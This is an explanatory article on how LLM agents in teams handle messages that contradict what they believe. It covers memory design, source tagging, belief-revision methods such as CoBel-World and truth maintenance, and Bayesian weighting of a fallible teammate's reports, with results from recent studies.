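# How LLM agents handle teammates' messages that contradict what they believe

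## Agents, beliefs and contradicting messages

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. Software describes a situation to the model in text, treats the model's reply as an action (open a door, run a test, send a message), carries it out and shows the model the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Developers also run several agents as a team, each with its own part of the job, and let them write to each other in ordinary language. Some of those messages contradict what the receiving agent already has on record.

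Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are working in a simulated house. Alice sees an apple in the kitchen. Ten minutes later, Bob writes to her that there is no apple there. Alice could believe him, ignore him, ask him what he means, or walk back and look. Each is the right choice in some circumstances.

### What an agent carries from step to step

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) explains that LLM calls are stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The text of each call therefore has to contain whatever the model needs to know about the situation and its history. This text is the context, and the context window is the limit on its length. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists three places where an LLM system can keep information: the model's parameters (the numbers set in training), the context window, and an external store such as a file or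 database.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$. The function $R$ fetches whatever seems relevant from the memory $M_t$, and the model $\pi_\theta$ picks an action $a_t$ given the goals $g_t$. Then $U$ writes the memory for the next step, using the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Bob's message is one more input. Most of the problems it can cause arise in $U$, which may append the message, summarise it, reconcile it with older entries or delete something to make room. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

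Long tasks overflow the context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its history, then starts a fresh window from the summary. Du points out that repeated summaries lose rare details. An entry like "saw an apple on the kitchen counter at 10:00, from the doorway" easily shrinks to "apple in kitchen", losing the time and vantage point that Alice will want when someone disputes that the apple is there.

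Some designers therefore give the agent a structured record. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) prompted each agent to maintain a written description of the key facts and revise it after every observation, because the agents could keep only the last two rounds of history. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used short symbolic statements about who believes what.

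### How a teammate's message gets in

*Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes three common ways for agents to pass information to each other: software pastes one agent's context into the next agent's prompt, the agents exchange messages in a fixed format, or they read and write a shared memory. In each case, the receiving model gets the information as text in its prompt.

Labelling a teammate's message is awkward because most chat models recognise only three kinds of message (system instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies). *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) discusses one workaround, passing the teammate's words off as the user's. But training makes models behave in a particular way towards users, and some become too agreeable, so they would defer to a teammate too readily. Davidson and colleagues instead added a prefix to each message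 to mark it as the other agent's, and explained this in the system instructions. Claude Code's experimental team feature does something similar. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate has its own context window, messages go through a mailbox file, and the software tells the receiver that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user. The receiver still has to judge whether the message is true.

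### In what sense an agent believes something

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "belief" applies to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers the quickest argument that it does, which is that models know Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper finds this too simple, because a model might represent Paris internally without believing anything about it. A belief is a special kind of representation, one that counts as defective if it is not true. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties the word to behaviour. A bare model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, and the more such a system does, the fewer caveats the word needs. It therefore needs fewer for an agent that walks to the kitchen because its notes place an apple there than for a bare model. Chalmers, in *What We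 Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers "quasi-belief", which means roughly that the agent behaves as a believer would and leaves open whether it really believes.

The modest reading of "belief" is enough to follow what a team of agents does. On this reading, a belief is anything about the task that an agent treats as true in its memory, context or answers. The word doesn't imply that the agent is conscious. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to the conversation thread rather than the model behind it. This fits teams well, because Alice and Bob can run on the same model and still believe different things if their context windows have held different text.

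An agent's beliefs can differ from what its model learned in training, because training text describes kitchens in general but not the current state of the kitchen the agent is in. *EvoBelief* (2026), a design for agents whose model stays frozen, separates three kinds of information. The model supplies general expectations (kitchens often have apples). One record holds what the agent currently believes (there is an apple on this counter) and is reset at the start of each episode. A second record persists across episodes and holds what the agent has learned about how this environment responds to actions (the fridge here opens only on the second pull).

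*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A context-memory conflict is between the prompt and the model's trained knowledge, an inter-context conflict is between two parts of the prompt, and an intra-memory conflict is within the trained knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) argues that facts that change over time are prone to intra-memory conflict, because the training text can contain contradictory versions of them. Alice's sighting and Bob's message are both in her prompt, so they form an inter-context conflict. Training may still slightly influence which one she believes, because "no apple in the kitchen" is a more surprising report than "no apple in the bathroom".

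### Why disagreement is normal

Neither Alice nor Bob can see the whole house. Researchers call such a setting partially observable: the world has a true state $s_t$, and an agent gets only an observation $o_t$, for example the contents of the room it is standing in. The textbook remedy is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world given all that the agent has observed and done:

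$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Du treats an LLM agent's memory as a messier version of the textbook belief state, with sentences in place of probabilities. *Belief Memory* (2026) objects that an observation is only partial evidence about the state, yet existing memory systems store the conclusion as settled fact and drop the uncertainty. The note "Apple in kitchen" is the same whether Alice held the apple or glimpsed something round and red.

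Researchers often deliberately give each agent only a partial view of the environment. Davidson and colleagues give two agents copies of the same maze, each with about half the cells hidden, so that only the two copies together show the whole maze. In Li and colleagues' game, three agents hunt for bombs in five rooms, and each sees only the contents of the room it is in. Agents in such teams can pool what they know only by sending messages. These messages can contradict an agent's beliefs even when no agent has made a mistake, since two agents who look at the same counter at different times can record different things.

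### Beliefs about beliefs

To make sense of Bob's message, Alice has to keep track of Bob as well as the apple. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind: estimating what others believe, want and intend, and predicting their actions from it. The beliefs involved come in orders, and the notation of Wang and colleagues, in which BEL stands for "believes", shows how they nest. Their scheme has the zero and first orders, and the second follows by one more nesting:

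- Zero-order, about the world: Alice BEL (apple IN kitchen)
- First-order, about Bob's belief: Alice BEL (Bob BEL (apple NOT IN kitchen))
- Second-order, about Bob's belief about Alice's: Alice BEL (Bob BEL (Alice BEL (apple IN kitchen)))

Alice can consistently believe that the apple is in the kitchen and that Bob thinks otherwise. A contradiction arises only when she considers adopting Bob's belief.

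The second-order belief changes what the message means. If Alice had told Bob about the apple, he knew she expected one there when he wrote, and his message is a correction. If she never mentioned it, he was only describing a room and didn't know he was contradicting anyone.

### Five reasons for one contradiction

"There is no apple in the kitchen." Bob could send that sentence, word for word, in all of the following situations.

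| What has happened | What would point to it | What Alice should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is wrong | Alice is still in the kitchen, with the apple in view | Keep the belief and tell Bob |
| Alice's observation is out of date | Bob looked after she did | Update |
| They mean different rooms or times | The house has two kitchens, or Bob looked before the shopping arrived | Ask which kitchen, and when |
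| Alice misread the message | On rereading, Bob's "kitchen" belongs to a list of rooms he has yet to search | Keep the belief, and ask if the wording is still unclear |
| Bob is reporting hearsay | Bob has not been near the kitchen | Ask who looked and when, or look again |

Evidence from web search suggests that blaming Bob for a contradiction is often a mistake. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators checked whether the pages retrieved for 458 search queries disagreed, and why. They found some kind of conflict in 297 queries and misinformation in 5. The breakdown in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) has 62 queries where the answer had changed over time, like the moved apple, and 115 where the differing answers could all be correct, like the two kitchens. These proportions will not carry over to teams, because search engines demote bad pages and there may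 be no such filter between Bob and Alice. The categories also leave out hearsay and misreading. Still, a contradiction can arise without anyone having made an error.

How quickly does a sighting go stale? *ERRAND* (2026), a method for maintaining agents' memories, models a recorded fact as something that stops holding at a rate $\lambda$ and comes back at a rate $\mu$. If the fact was true when Alice recorded it, the probability that it no longer holds after a time $t$ works out as

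$$q(t) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\right)$$

Suppose people in this house take the apple away at a rate of 0.1 per minute and put one back at 0.05 per minute (invented numbers). After ten minutes $q$ is about 0.52, so even before Bob writes anything, Alice's sighting gives only about an even chance that the apple is still there.

A message can also invalidate an old belief without explicitly denying it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this implicit conflict in *STALE*. If Bob had written that he had just baked the last of the fruit, his message would not explicitly negate "apple in kitchen", and Alice would have to infer that the belief no longer held.

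When two agents mean different things, neither keeping nor updating a belief resolves the misunderstanding. Davidson and colleagues show a dialogue in which one agent gives maze positions as row then column and its partner reads them as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mix-up was not apparent at the outset. An agent that gives way in such an exchange may needlessly discard a true belief, when asking its partner a question would take only one message.

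Secondhand messages are easy to misjudge. If Bob passes on what a third agent, Charlie, told him, the message's reliability depends on Charlie's eyesight and when Charlie looked, however dependable Bob is. If Charlie later writes to Alice directly, she has still heard about only one look at the kitchen.

Looking again works whatever the cause, but it can use up actions. *ERRAND* deducts a number of actions for each deliberate recheck and limits how many the agent may use this way, while a check on the agent's route uses none. So Alice should look if she is passing the kitchen anyway, or if a lot depends on the apple. Finding it would tell her where the apple is now, but not whether Bob had overlooked it or had been in the other kitchen, which she needs to know before she decides how far to trust his next message.

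### From receipt to response

A bare agent gets Bob's message in its prompt and produces an action, so any weighing of the message against its beliefs happens inside that one model call. Other designs split the work into steps. Wang and colleagues prompt the model separately to update its beliefs about the world and about the teammate, then have it look for mismatched beliefs and conflicting plans before it decides whether to reply. For Alice, the full process has six steps.

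1. She records the message as Bob's report, with the time and his wording, and leaves her own sighting as it stands.
2. She compares it with her observations, her memory and her plan. A plan to fetch the apple is in trouble even if she has forgotten why she made it.
3. She weighs the two sides: who looked, how long ago, and how reliable Bob has been on this kind of question. A probability calculation can turn these into a figure for how likely the apple is to be there.
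4. She decides whether to keep her belief, update it, ask or look again. If nothing depends on the apple she can also leave the matter open, provided her notes show that it is open.
5. She acts on the decision, and if Bob is the one with the wrong belief, she tells him.
6. She revises her picture of Bob. Whatever she concludes about the apple, she now knows something about what he believes and can use it to predict what he will do, for instance that he will look for apples somewhere other than the kitchen.

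## Keeping what was seen apart from what was told

Suppose Alice's only notes about an apple are "apple in kitchen" and "no apple in kitchen". One records what she saw and the other what Bob told her, but she can no longer tell which is which. She therefore can't ask Bob when he looked, and if he later admits that he was in the wrong room, she won't know which line to cross out. She could have avoided this by writing "I saw an apple in the kitchen" and "Bob says there is no apple in the kitchen". Those two sentences don't contradict each other, so she can keep both until she finds out who is right.

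Programmers of software agents had a way to separate what an agent saw from what it was told before LLMs existed. In the agent programming language AgentSpeak, every belief carries a tag for its source, as *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains. The tag is "percept" for something the agent perceived, "self" for a note it made itself, or the name of the agent that sent the claim. LLM agents mostly keep their memories as prose, where nothing requires them to record the source. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame flat text for what psychologists call source-monitoring errors, as when a person remembers a story but not whether they lived it or heard it.

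Labeling a message with its sender's name helps. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) privately told two copies of a small model which priority to follow, such as speed or reliability, and had each choose a delivery service. One copy then read the other's explanation of its choice and had to state its own original priority. Qwen3-4B gave its partner's priority instead in 14.6% of answers when the explanation was unlabeled, but never when it carried the partner's name. Llama-3.1-8B didn't make this mistake in either case. Both models went wrong about half the time when one copy read the other's internal memory directly, laid over its own, instead of a text message. A text message labeled with its sender's name therefore seems a fairly safe way to receive a claim, though it is harder to keep the label attached while the agent rewrites its notes.

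### A belief record without sources

Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing beliefs down can help a team even without source tags. In their game, three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie must find and defuse five bombs. Defusing a bomb takes one to three cuts with coloured wire cutters, used in the right order. Each agent carries only two of the three colours, so the agents often need each other. An agent learns a bomb's colour sequence by inspecting it, and can send both teammates a text message every round. A team gets 30 rounds and can score at most 90 points.

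In one condition, each agent also kept the written record of its beliefs, a page with headings for the map, the agents' locations and tools, and the bombs. For example, when Alpha inspected bomb 1, it changed the bomb's sequence in its record from "unknown" to "red".

Teams of GPT-4 agents scored the full 90 points with or without the record, but the record cut the average time they needed from 28.3 rounds to 12.3. This was close to the 11.0 rounds needed by a reinforcement-learning team that had trained on the game for 45 million steps, but well behind the 6.0 needed by a central planner with complete information. Each condition had three trials. Part of the gain may not have come from tracking beliefs, because the record also repeated the map and the list of tools, which the agents tended to overlook. With the record, the share of their actions that were valid in the game rose from 71.8%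 to 86.1%.

Li and colleagues also quizzed the agents during play, and human annotators checked the answers against the complete log. On first-order questions, such as whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5, the record raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.0% to 80.1%. On second-order questions, such as whether Charlie knows that the agent knows what is in Room 5, accuracy rose from 64.3% to nearly 70%. The record had no entries for teammates' beliefs, so the agents had to work those out each time.

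It had no entries for sources either. According to its opening line, the beliefs came from the agent's observations and from "interactions with your teammates", but the entries below didn't show which came from which. "Bomb 3: located in Room 5, sequence red-green" looks the same whether Alpha inspected the bomb or Bravo reported it in a message. Some messages in this game were false. An agent would announce a move to Room 8 and fail because no hallway led there, and its teammates would assume that it had seen the room. "Alpha said it was moving to Room 8" would have remained true after the failed move, while "Alpha has seen Room 8" was never true.

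### How CoBel-World separates Alice's beliefs from Bob's

Li and colleagues suggested extending the record to cover what other agents know. CoBel-World, a design by Wang and colleagues, does this with the BEL notation. Its grammar is:

$$s ::= \langle e_i, \text{PRED}, e_j \rangle \mid \langle e_i, \text{PROP}, v \rangle$$

$$b^0 ::= n_i \ \text{BEL} \ s \qquad\qquad b^1 ::= n_i \ \text{BEL} \ (n_j \ \text{BEL} \ s)$$

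A state $s$ links one entity to another by a relation (apple IN bedroom) or gives an entity a property with a value (bedroom EXPLORED part). Before the task starts, Alice drafts a list of permitted sentence patterns, Bob criticises it, and Alice revises it. The list that Wang and colleagues print has eight patterns for zero-order beliefs ($b^0$), which are about the house, and the same eight for first-order beliefs ($b^1$), which are about a teammate's beliefs.

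If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, she records Alice BEL (Bob HOLD banana). If Bob writes "I found an apple in the bedroom", she records Alice BEL (Bob BEL (apple IN bedroom)). The extra BEL separates his claim from what she has seen herself.

The agent updates the two kinds of belief in separate calls to the model:

$$b_t^0 = \text{LLM}_{\text{update zero}}(\mathcal{R}, o_t), \qquad o_t = (o_v, o_c)$$

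$$b_t^1 = \text{LLM}_{\text{update first}}(\mathcal{R}, o_c)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the list of patterns, $o_v$ is what the agent sees and $o_c$ is what its teammates tell it. The model uses both what the agent sees and the messages to produce beliefs about the house, but only the messages to produce beliefs about Bob. For beliefs about Bob, the model is prompted to infer what he could have learned from the conversation, so that Alice doesn't assume he knows things that only she knows.

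However, messages feed into both updates, which partly undoes the separation. The zero-order prompt has the model extract what Alice can learn from the dialogue and record it as her beliefs. Bob's claim that the apple is in the bedroom can therefore be recorded twice, once as Bob's belief and once as Alice BEL (apple IN bedroom), with no sign that it came from him. Alice makes her own plans from the zero-order beliefs, so she uses the version that doesn't identify Bob as the source.

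Wang and colleagues modelled the scheme on the Bayesian filter, the standard way to update a belief state:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief $b(s)$ for the changes the world may have undergone, weighting each change by its probability $T$. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the new observation $o'$ was likely. CoBel-World follows the same order of steps without doing the arithmetic. Neither its update equations nor the prompts for them include the previous belief, so there is no set step in which Alice compares Bob's message with what she saw ten minutes earlier.

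After updating, the agent predicts. From its zero-order beliefs, the goal $G$ and the progress so far $P$, the model guesses where the missing objects are and makes a plan. It then does the same from Bob's side:

$$b_{t+1}^1 = \text{LLM}_{\text{reason}}(b_t^1, G, P), \qquad \bar{\pi}_{t+1} = \text{LLM}_{\text{plan}}(b_{t+1}^1, G, P)$$

The result $\bar{\pi}_{t+1}$ is a set of three plans that Bob might follow. Later theory-of-mind methods refine this kind of simple partner model.

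Finally, Alice decides whether to speak. The model checks for misaligned beliefs (only Bob knows where the apple is) and clashing plans (both are about to search the living room). If it finds a serious problem, Alice sends Bob her plan and the facts he lacks. Otherwise she continues her task. The check works best when Bob lacks information. If Alice believes the apple is in the kitchen and Bob believes it isn't, the prompt tells her to list what she knows and send it to him. It doesn't tell her to ask when he looked or to consider that he may be right.

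### What the tests of CoBel-World measured

Wang and colleagues tested CoBel-World in two household simulations. In TDW-MAT, two agents have 3,000 frames of simulated time to carry ten objects to a bed. In C-WAH, they do chores such as setting a table and are scored on how few steps they take. CoBel-World was compared with CoELA, in which agents write messages from a template at every step, and CaPo, in which certain events trigger rounds of discussion. Compared with the stronger of these two designs in each setting, CoBel-World cut communication by 64 to 79% and improved efficiency by 4 to 28%. With GPT-4o on TDW-MAT, its agents delivered 85.1% of the objects and used about 900 tokens (word fragments) on messages, while CoELA's delivered 80.7% and used about 2,500. A CoBel-World agent paired with a CoELA agent delivered 73%, compared with 63% for two CoELA agents in the same test.

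An ablation, which removes one component at a time, suggests where the benefit comes from. On C-WAH with GPT-4o, the full system took 52 steps. It took 55 when the agents kept their beliefs in ordinary sentences instead of symbols, and 68 without the part that updates beliefs, predicts plans and decides whether to speak. The notation matters little here, since three steps is a small difference when repeated runs of the full system vary by about one and a half. Thinking about the teammate matters much more, since without it the system did worse than either rival, which took about 60 steps each.

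No condition in the ablation gives the agents false messages, so it does not show that separating sources protects an agent from a teammate's mistakes. Agents should also rarely make mistakes about what they see, because this version of C-WAH gives each one a complete list of the objects in its room. An agent therefore saves the 16 steps by modelling a partner who is nearly always right.

### When a false belief enters the record

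The agents introduced some errors of their own. In one log that Wang and colleagues analyse, Alice tells Bob that she has explored part of the office and will keep exploring it and carry objects to the bed. Bob's record then gains the entry Bob BEL (Alice BEL (bed IN office)), although Alice never said the bed was in the office. The model had joined two nouns from the same sentence, and the entry looks normal because "bed IN room" is a permitted pattern.

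Wang and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce plausible falsehoods, and warn that such entries influence what the agent does next. Once the misplaced bed is in the record, Bob will use it to predict where Alice is heading, and perhaps to decide that he doesn't need to tell her where the bed really is. In another log, Bob expects oranges and bread in the kitchen because kitchens usually have them, although the simulator places objects at random, and his suggested plan starts there. In a third, he tells Alice that he is about to put a loaf of bread into an orange, which is impossible.

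A link from the misplaced bed to Alice's sentence would have let Bob reread it and notice the mistake. MEMIR, the memory format that Jin and colleagues propose, requires such links. A claim counts as a fact only if it points to at least one verbatim stretch of the original conversation. On BEAM-100K, a test of questions about very long dialogues, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points, ahead of 40.7 for the next best memory system, and it scored 32.3 against 20.6 on the questions about resolving contradictions. A score of 32.3 is still low, and a model can misread the original words even when it has a link to them.

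### What Alice's record needs

Here is a record that would let Alice deal with Bob's message.

| No. | Entry | Source | Time of observation | Scope | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple on the counter | Alice saw it from the doorway | 10:00 | Downstairs kitchen | Her own sighting |
| 2 | "There is no apple in the kitchen" | Bob, in a message at 10:10 | Not known | Not known | Bob's word |
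| 3 | Someone has taken the apple | Alice inferred it | None | Downstairs kitchen | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Plan: search the living room for another | Alice decided it | None | Living room | 3 |

The two "not known" cells are useful in themselves, because they tell her what to ask Bob.

**Source.** An entry needs to name whoever made the claim and preferably quote their wording, because claims change quickly without such a record. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims along chains of five agents, each of which summarised the claim for the next. When the agents passed on plain text, 62.7% of claims arrived with their meaning intact in chains that used one model throughout, and 31.3% did in chains of five different models. Passing each claim in a form that also recorded its source, evidence, support status and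 handling history raised these figures to 97.0% and 95.7%. Some of the gain may come from the form having a slot for the claim, which agents could copy, but Cao and Dou did not test the components separately. The method also doesn't check whether claims are true, so it preserves false ones just as well.

Naming the source of a claim may not be enough to make an agent cautious. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave an agent a false note that an employee was an administrator, then had it rule on the employee's access requests. When the note stated this flatly, all five models tested wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which dropped to 47%. Changing the wording to "rumor has it" brought four of the models down to zero. The models responded much more to how confident the note sounded than to whose claim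 it was. This is a problem because memory tools tend to remove expressions of doubt. Two of them, mem0 and LangMem, turned a casual remark into a firm fact, which the agent kept following after it was no longer true. In a test where the agent could also check a reliable staff directory, all three models tested made every decision correctly.

A model summarizing a claim is more likely to keep a doubt about it if the doubt is in a labelled field than if it is in brackets at the end of a sentence. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote the same 60 claims both ways, with fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date, and had models summarize them very briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of cases with the fields and 14.4% with the brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. The fields helped least with claims whose sources disagreed, because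 one source field had to hold two names. Alice should therefore keep her sighting and Bob's report as two entries rather than merge them into one marked "disputed".

The important time is when somebody looked, which may be well before the message arrived. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes teams of LLM agents that defend an area against intruders. Each record holds an intruder's position and velocity, the step at which a sensor detected it, and the agent that observed it. When two records for the same intruder differ, the agent keeps the one with the later observation. Relaying a record doesn't change its observation time. The rule is safe in that simulation because the sensors never err. In the house, Bob may have looked later than Alice and still overlooked the apple, so the later time is a reason to favour his report but doesn't prove it correct.

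The **scope** of a record is what it applies to, so "the kitchen" must refer to one particular kitchen. CoBel-World does this well by giving every room and object in its record an ID number. In other work, the scope may be a version of a file or the task to which a decision applies. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents that rejoin a team after an absence, also records when each item is valid and which role may act on it.

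### Taking a claim back

At 10:15 Bob writes again to say he meant the upstairs kitchen. Alice can now fill in the scope of entry 2, and the contradiction disappears. But entry 3, which she inferred from entries 1 and 2, no longer follows. Entry 4 depended on entry 3, so she should also cancel the search of the living room. Entry 1 still stands, although the sighting is now fifteen minutes old. Without the last column, Alice could correct Bob's report and still search the living room.

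Truth maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979, automate this bookkeeping. They store the justification for each belief, and when a justification fails they follow the links to everything that depended on it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, state the rule with sets. If $E_0$ is all the evidence and $R$ is the part that someone withdraws, then what remains is

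$$E_1 = E_0 \setminus R$$

and a conclusion stands if it still follows from $E_1$. Withdrawing a claim is different from asserting its opposite. If Bob had simply taken back "there is no apple in the kitchen", that would not have been a report that there is one. A conclusion can also outlive one of its reasons. Had Charlie separately reported apples in the living room, Alice's plan to search there would still make sense.

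LLMs often abandon a conclusion that survives in this way. Park and colleagues told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, and so remained the right choice, the models kept it only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal made a different candidate the right choice, they chose correctly 93.1% of the time. Apparently, the models often rejected a conclusion because one reason for it was gone. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

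The opposite failure, keeping a conclusion after its support is gone, is common when memory holds unlinked facts. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated long chats in which an agent publishes software. In one, a library passes its security check because the model it uses passes, and that model passes because its signing key is valid. Many sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. The agent's note that the library passed was accurate when written, but it contains no reference to the key. With a memory of unlinked facts, the agent published 62% of the items that should have failed for reasons like this.

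Their remedy, Tether, has the agent list what each verdict rests on as it records the verdict, while that information is still in view. Before the agent reads a verdict again, ordinary code follows the links through the whole memory. If any support has failed, the code changes "passed" to "unsettled", which prompts the agent to check again. The rate of unsafe publications fell to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than an agent that verifies everything. The list is the weak point. When the user explained the dependencies in a different session from the verdict, the rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Alice would do the equivalent by filling in "rests on 1 and 2" as she draws the inference, rather than trying to reconstruct it afterwards.

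Alice should also mark old entries as superseded instead of erasing them. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. If a hotel sells out, the note that it has rooms becomes superseded, a claim that relied on the note needs verification, and the decision to book becomes historical. All of the text stays available. Without the step that follows links between entries, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, but that difference is too small to be sure of, and the benchmark supplied the links ready-made. Alice should keep Bob's original message mainly because it explains what he did between 10:10 and 10:15. Mem0, by contrast, overwrites or deletes facts when it updates them and loses the record of where they came from, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026).

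Links can only cover dependencies that somebody wrote down. Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on implicit conflicts, such as a change of destination that makes a train recommendation useless. TRACE uses a model to look for events that could cause such a conflict, then checks each candidate against the record. With Qwen3.5 it reached 52.3% accuracy, while the best of the other methods tested on all three actor models reached 30.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash it reached 88.8%, so its accuracy depends a good deal on the model that looks for the events.

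Summaries make retraction harder still. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, and asks how the agent should revise them. If Alice condensed her notes at 10:12 to "apple gone, searching living room", there is no longer an entry 2 to correct when Bob's correction arrives at 10:15. A summary that kept the entry numbers would avoid this. It would not correct Charlie's belief if Alice has already told him that the apple is gone, or fix an error in a record that the whole team uses.

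## How far a contradicting message should move a belief

Alice's record now contains both her own sighting of an apple in the kitchen and Bob's report that there is no apple there. Suppose she has checked that they both mean the same kitchen. If she can put numbers on how sure she was and how often Bob is right, she can use probability theory to calculate exactly how sure to be after reading his message.

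### Bayes' rule for a fallible teammate

Write $A$ for "there is an apple in the kitchen" and $m$ for the event that Bob reports there is none. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility once his message has arrived:

$$P(A \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(m)}, \qquad P(\neg A \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}{P(m)}$$

Dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(m)$, the overall chance of getting such a message, which Alice would struggle to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

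$$\frac{P(A \mid m)}{P(\neg A \mid m)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(m \mid A)}{P(m \mid \neg A)}$$

The new odds that the apple is there are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how likely Bob was to send this message if the apple is there divided by how likely he was to send it if the apple is gone.

Suppose Alice is 90% sure there is an apple, which is odds of 9 to 1, and Bob tells her there isn't one. Bob is right 80% of the time whether or not there is an apple, so he would say this with probability 0.2 if there were an apple and 0.8 if there weren't. His message therefore multiplies her odds by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, which lowers them from 9 to 2.25. That is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. She should still expect to find the apple, but she has more reason to check before relying on it.

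The same arithmetic covers a message from Charlie, who is as reliable as Bob, and a sighting that has gone stale.

| Alice's sighting | Who denies the apple | Odds that it is there | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Bob | 9 × ¼ = 2.25 | 69% |
| Fresh | Bob and Charlie, who each looked | 9 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.56 | 36% |
| Fresh | Bob, and Charlie repeating Bob | 9 × ¼ × 1 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Old, so she starts at 60% | Bob | 1.5 × ¼ = 0.375 | 27% |

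When Charlie only repeats Bob, he would have sent the same message whether or not the apple was there, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The starting odds already account for the sighting's age, because they fell as it got older.

A single contradicting report from Bob should tip Alice below 50% only if his reliability is higher than her own confidence. His reliability is 80%, so his report should tip her when her sighting is old and she is 60% confident, but not when it is fresh and she is 90% confident. Always trusting her own sighting would therefore be a mistake when it is old. Always going with the majority fails too, because two teammates contradict her in both of the middle rows, yet the apple is probably gone in one and probably there in the other.

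The assumption that Bob is equally reliable whether or not there is an apple may be wrong, because people and cameras miss apples more often than they report ones that aren't there. Suppose Bob misses an apple 40% of the time and reports a nonexistent one only 5% of the time. Then "no apple" has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95, and Alice's belief that there is an apple falls only to 79%. "There is an apple" would multiply her odds by 12. Alice would have to estimate these error rates by comparing Bob's earlier reports with what turned out to be true.

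### When two reports are really one

Whether Alice ends at 36% or 69% depends on whether Charlie looked, and his message may not reveal it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that reads only the reports can settle this in general. Two agents can word the same hearsay differently, and two agents who each looked can write the same sentence. An extra report $Z$ is worthless, in Bara's definition, when

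$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

which means that anyone who already has the reports $R$ learns nothing more from $Z$ about $\Theta$, the true state of the world.

Treating reports on the same document as independent quickly produces false confidence. Bara had LLM agents report on invented documents, then combined their reports as if each were new evidence. With one report, the resulting range of values contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, that fell to 26.3%, because the range kept narrowing although the evidence hadn't grown. Filtering out similar-looking reports helped little, because the filter's results depended heavily on the reports' form and hardly at all on how many separate sources they came from.

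Even if Charlie looks for himself, his report may not be fully independent of Bob's. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that agents sharing a base model, a prompt or a document collection tend to make the same errors, and proposes counting such a group as roughly one vote. If Bob and Charlie run on a model that mistakes red apples for tomatoes, their two reports of a tomato are weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

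How much less? Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, describe the dependence between two reports by $\delta$, the correlation between one being right and the other being right. If each is right with probability $r$, their model implies that two denials multiply Alice's odds by

$$\frac{(1-r)^2 + \delta\, r(1-r)}{r^2 + \delta\, r(1-r)}$$

The numerator is the probability that both reports are wrong, and the denominator is the probability that both are right. With $r = 0.8$, the ratio is 1/16 for independent reports and 1/4 for copies, as in the table. At $\delta = 0.5$ it is 1/6, which leaves Alice's belief at 60%. Charlie's report then moves her belief less than a third as far as an independent report would.

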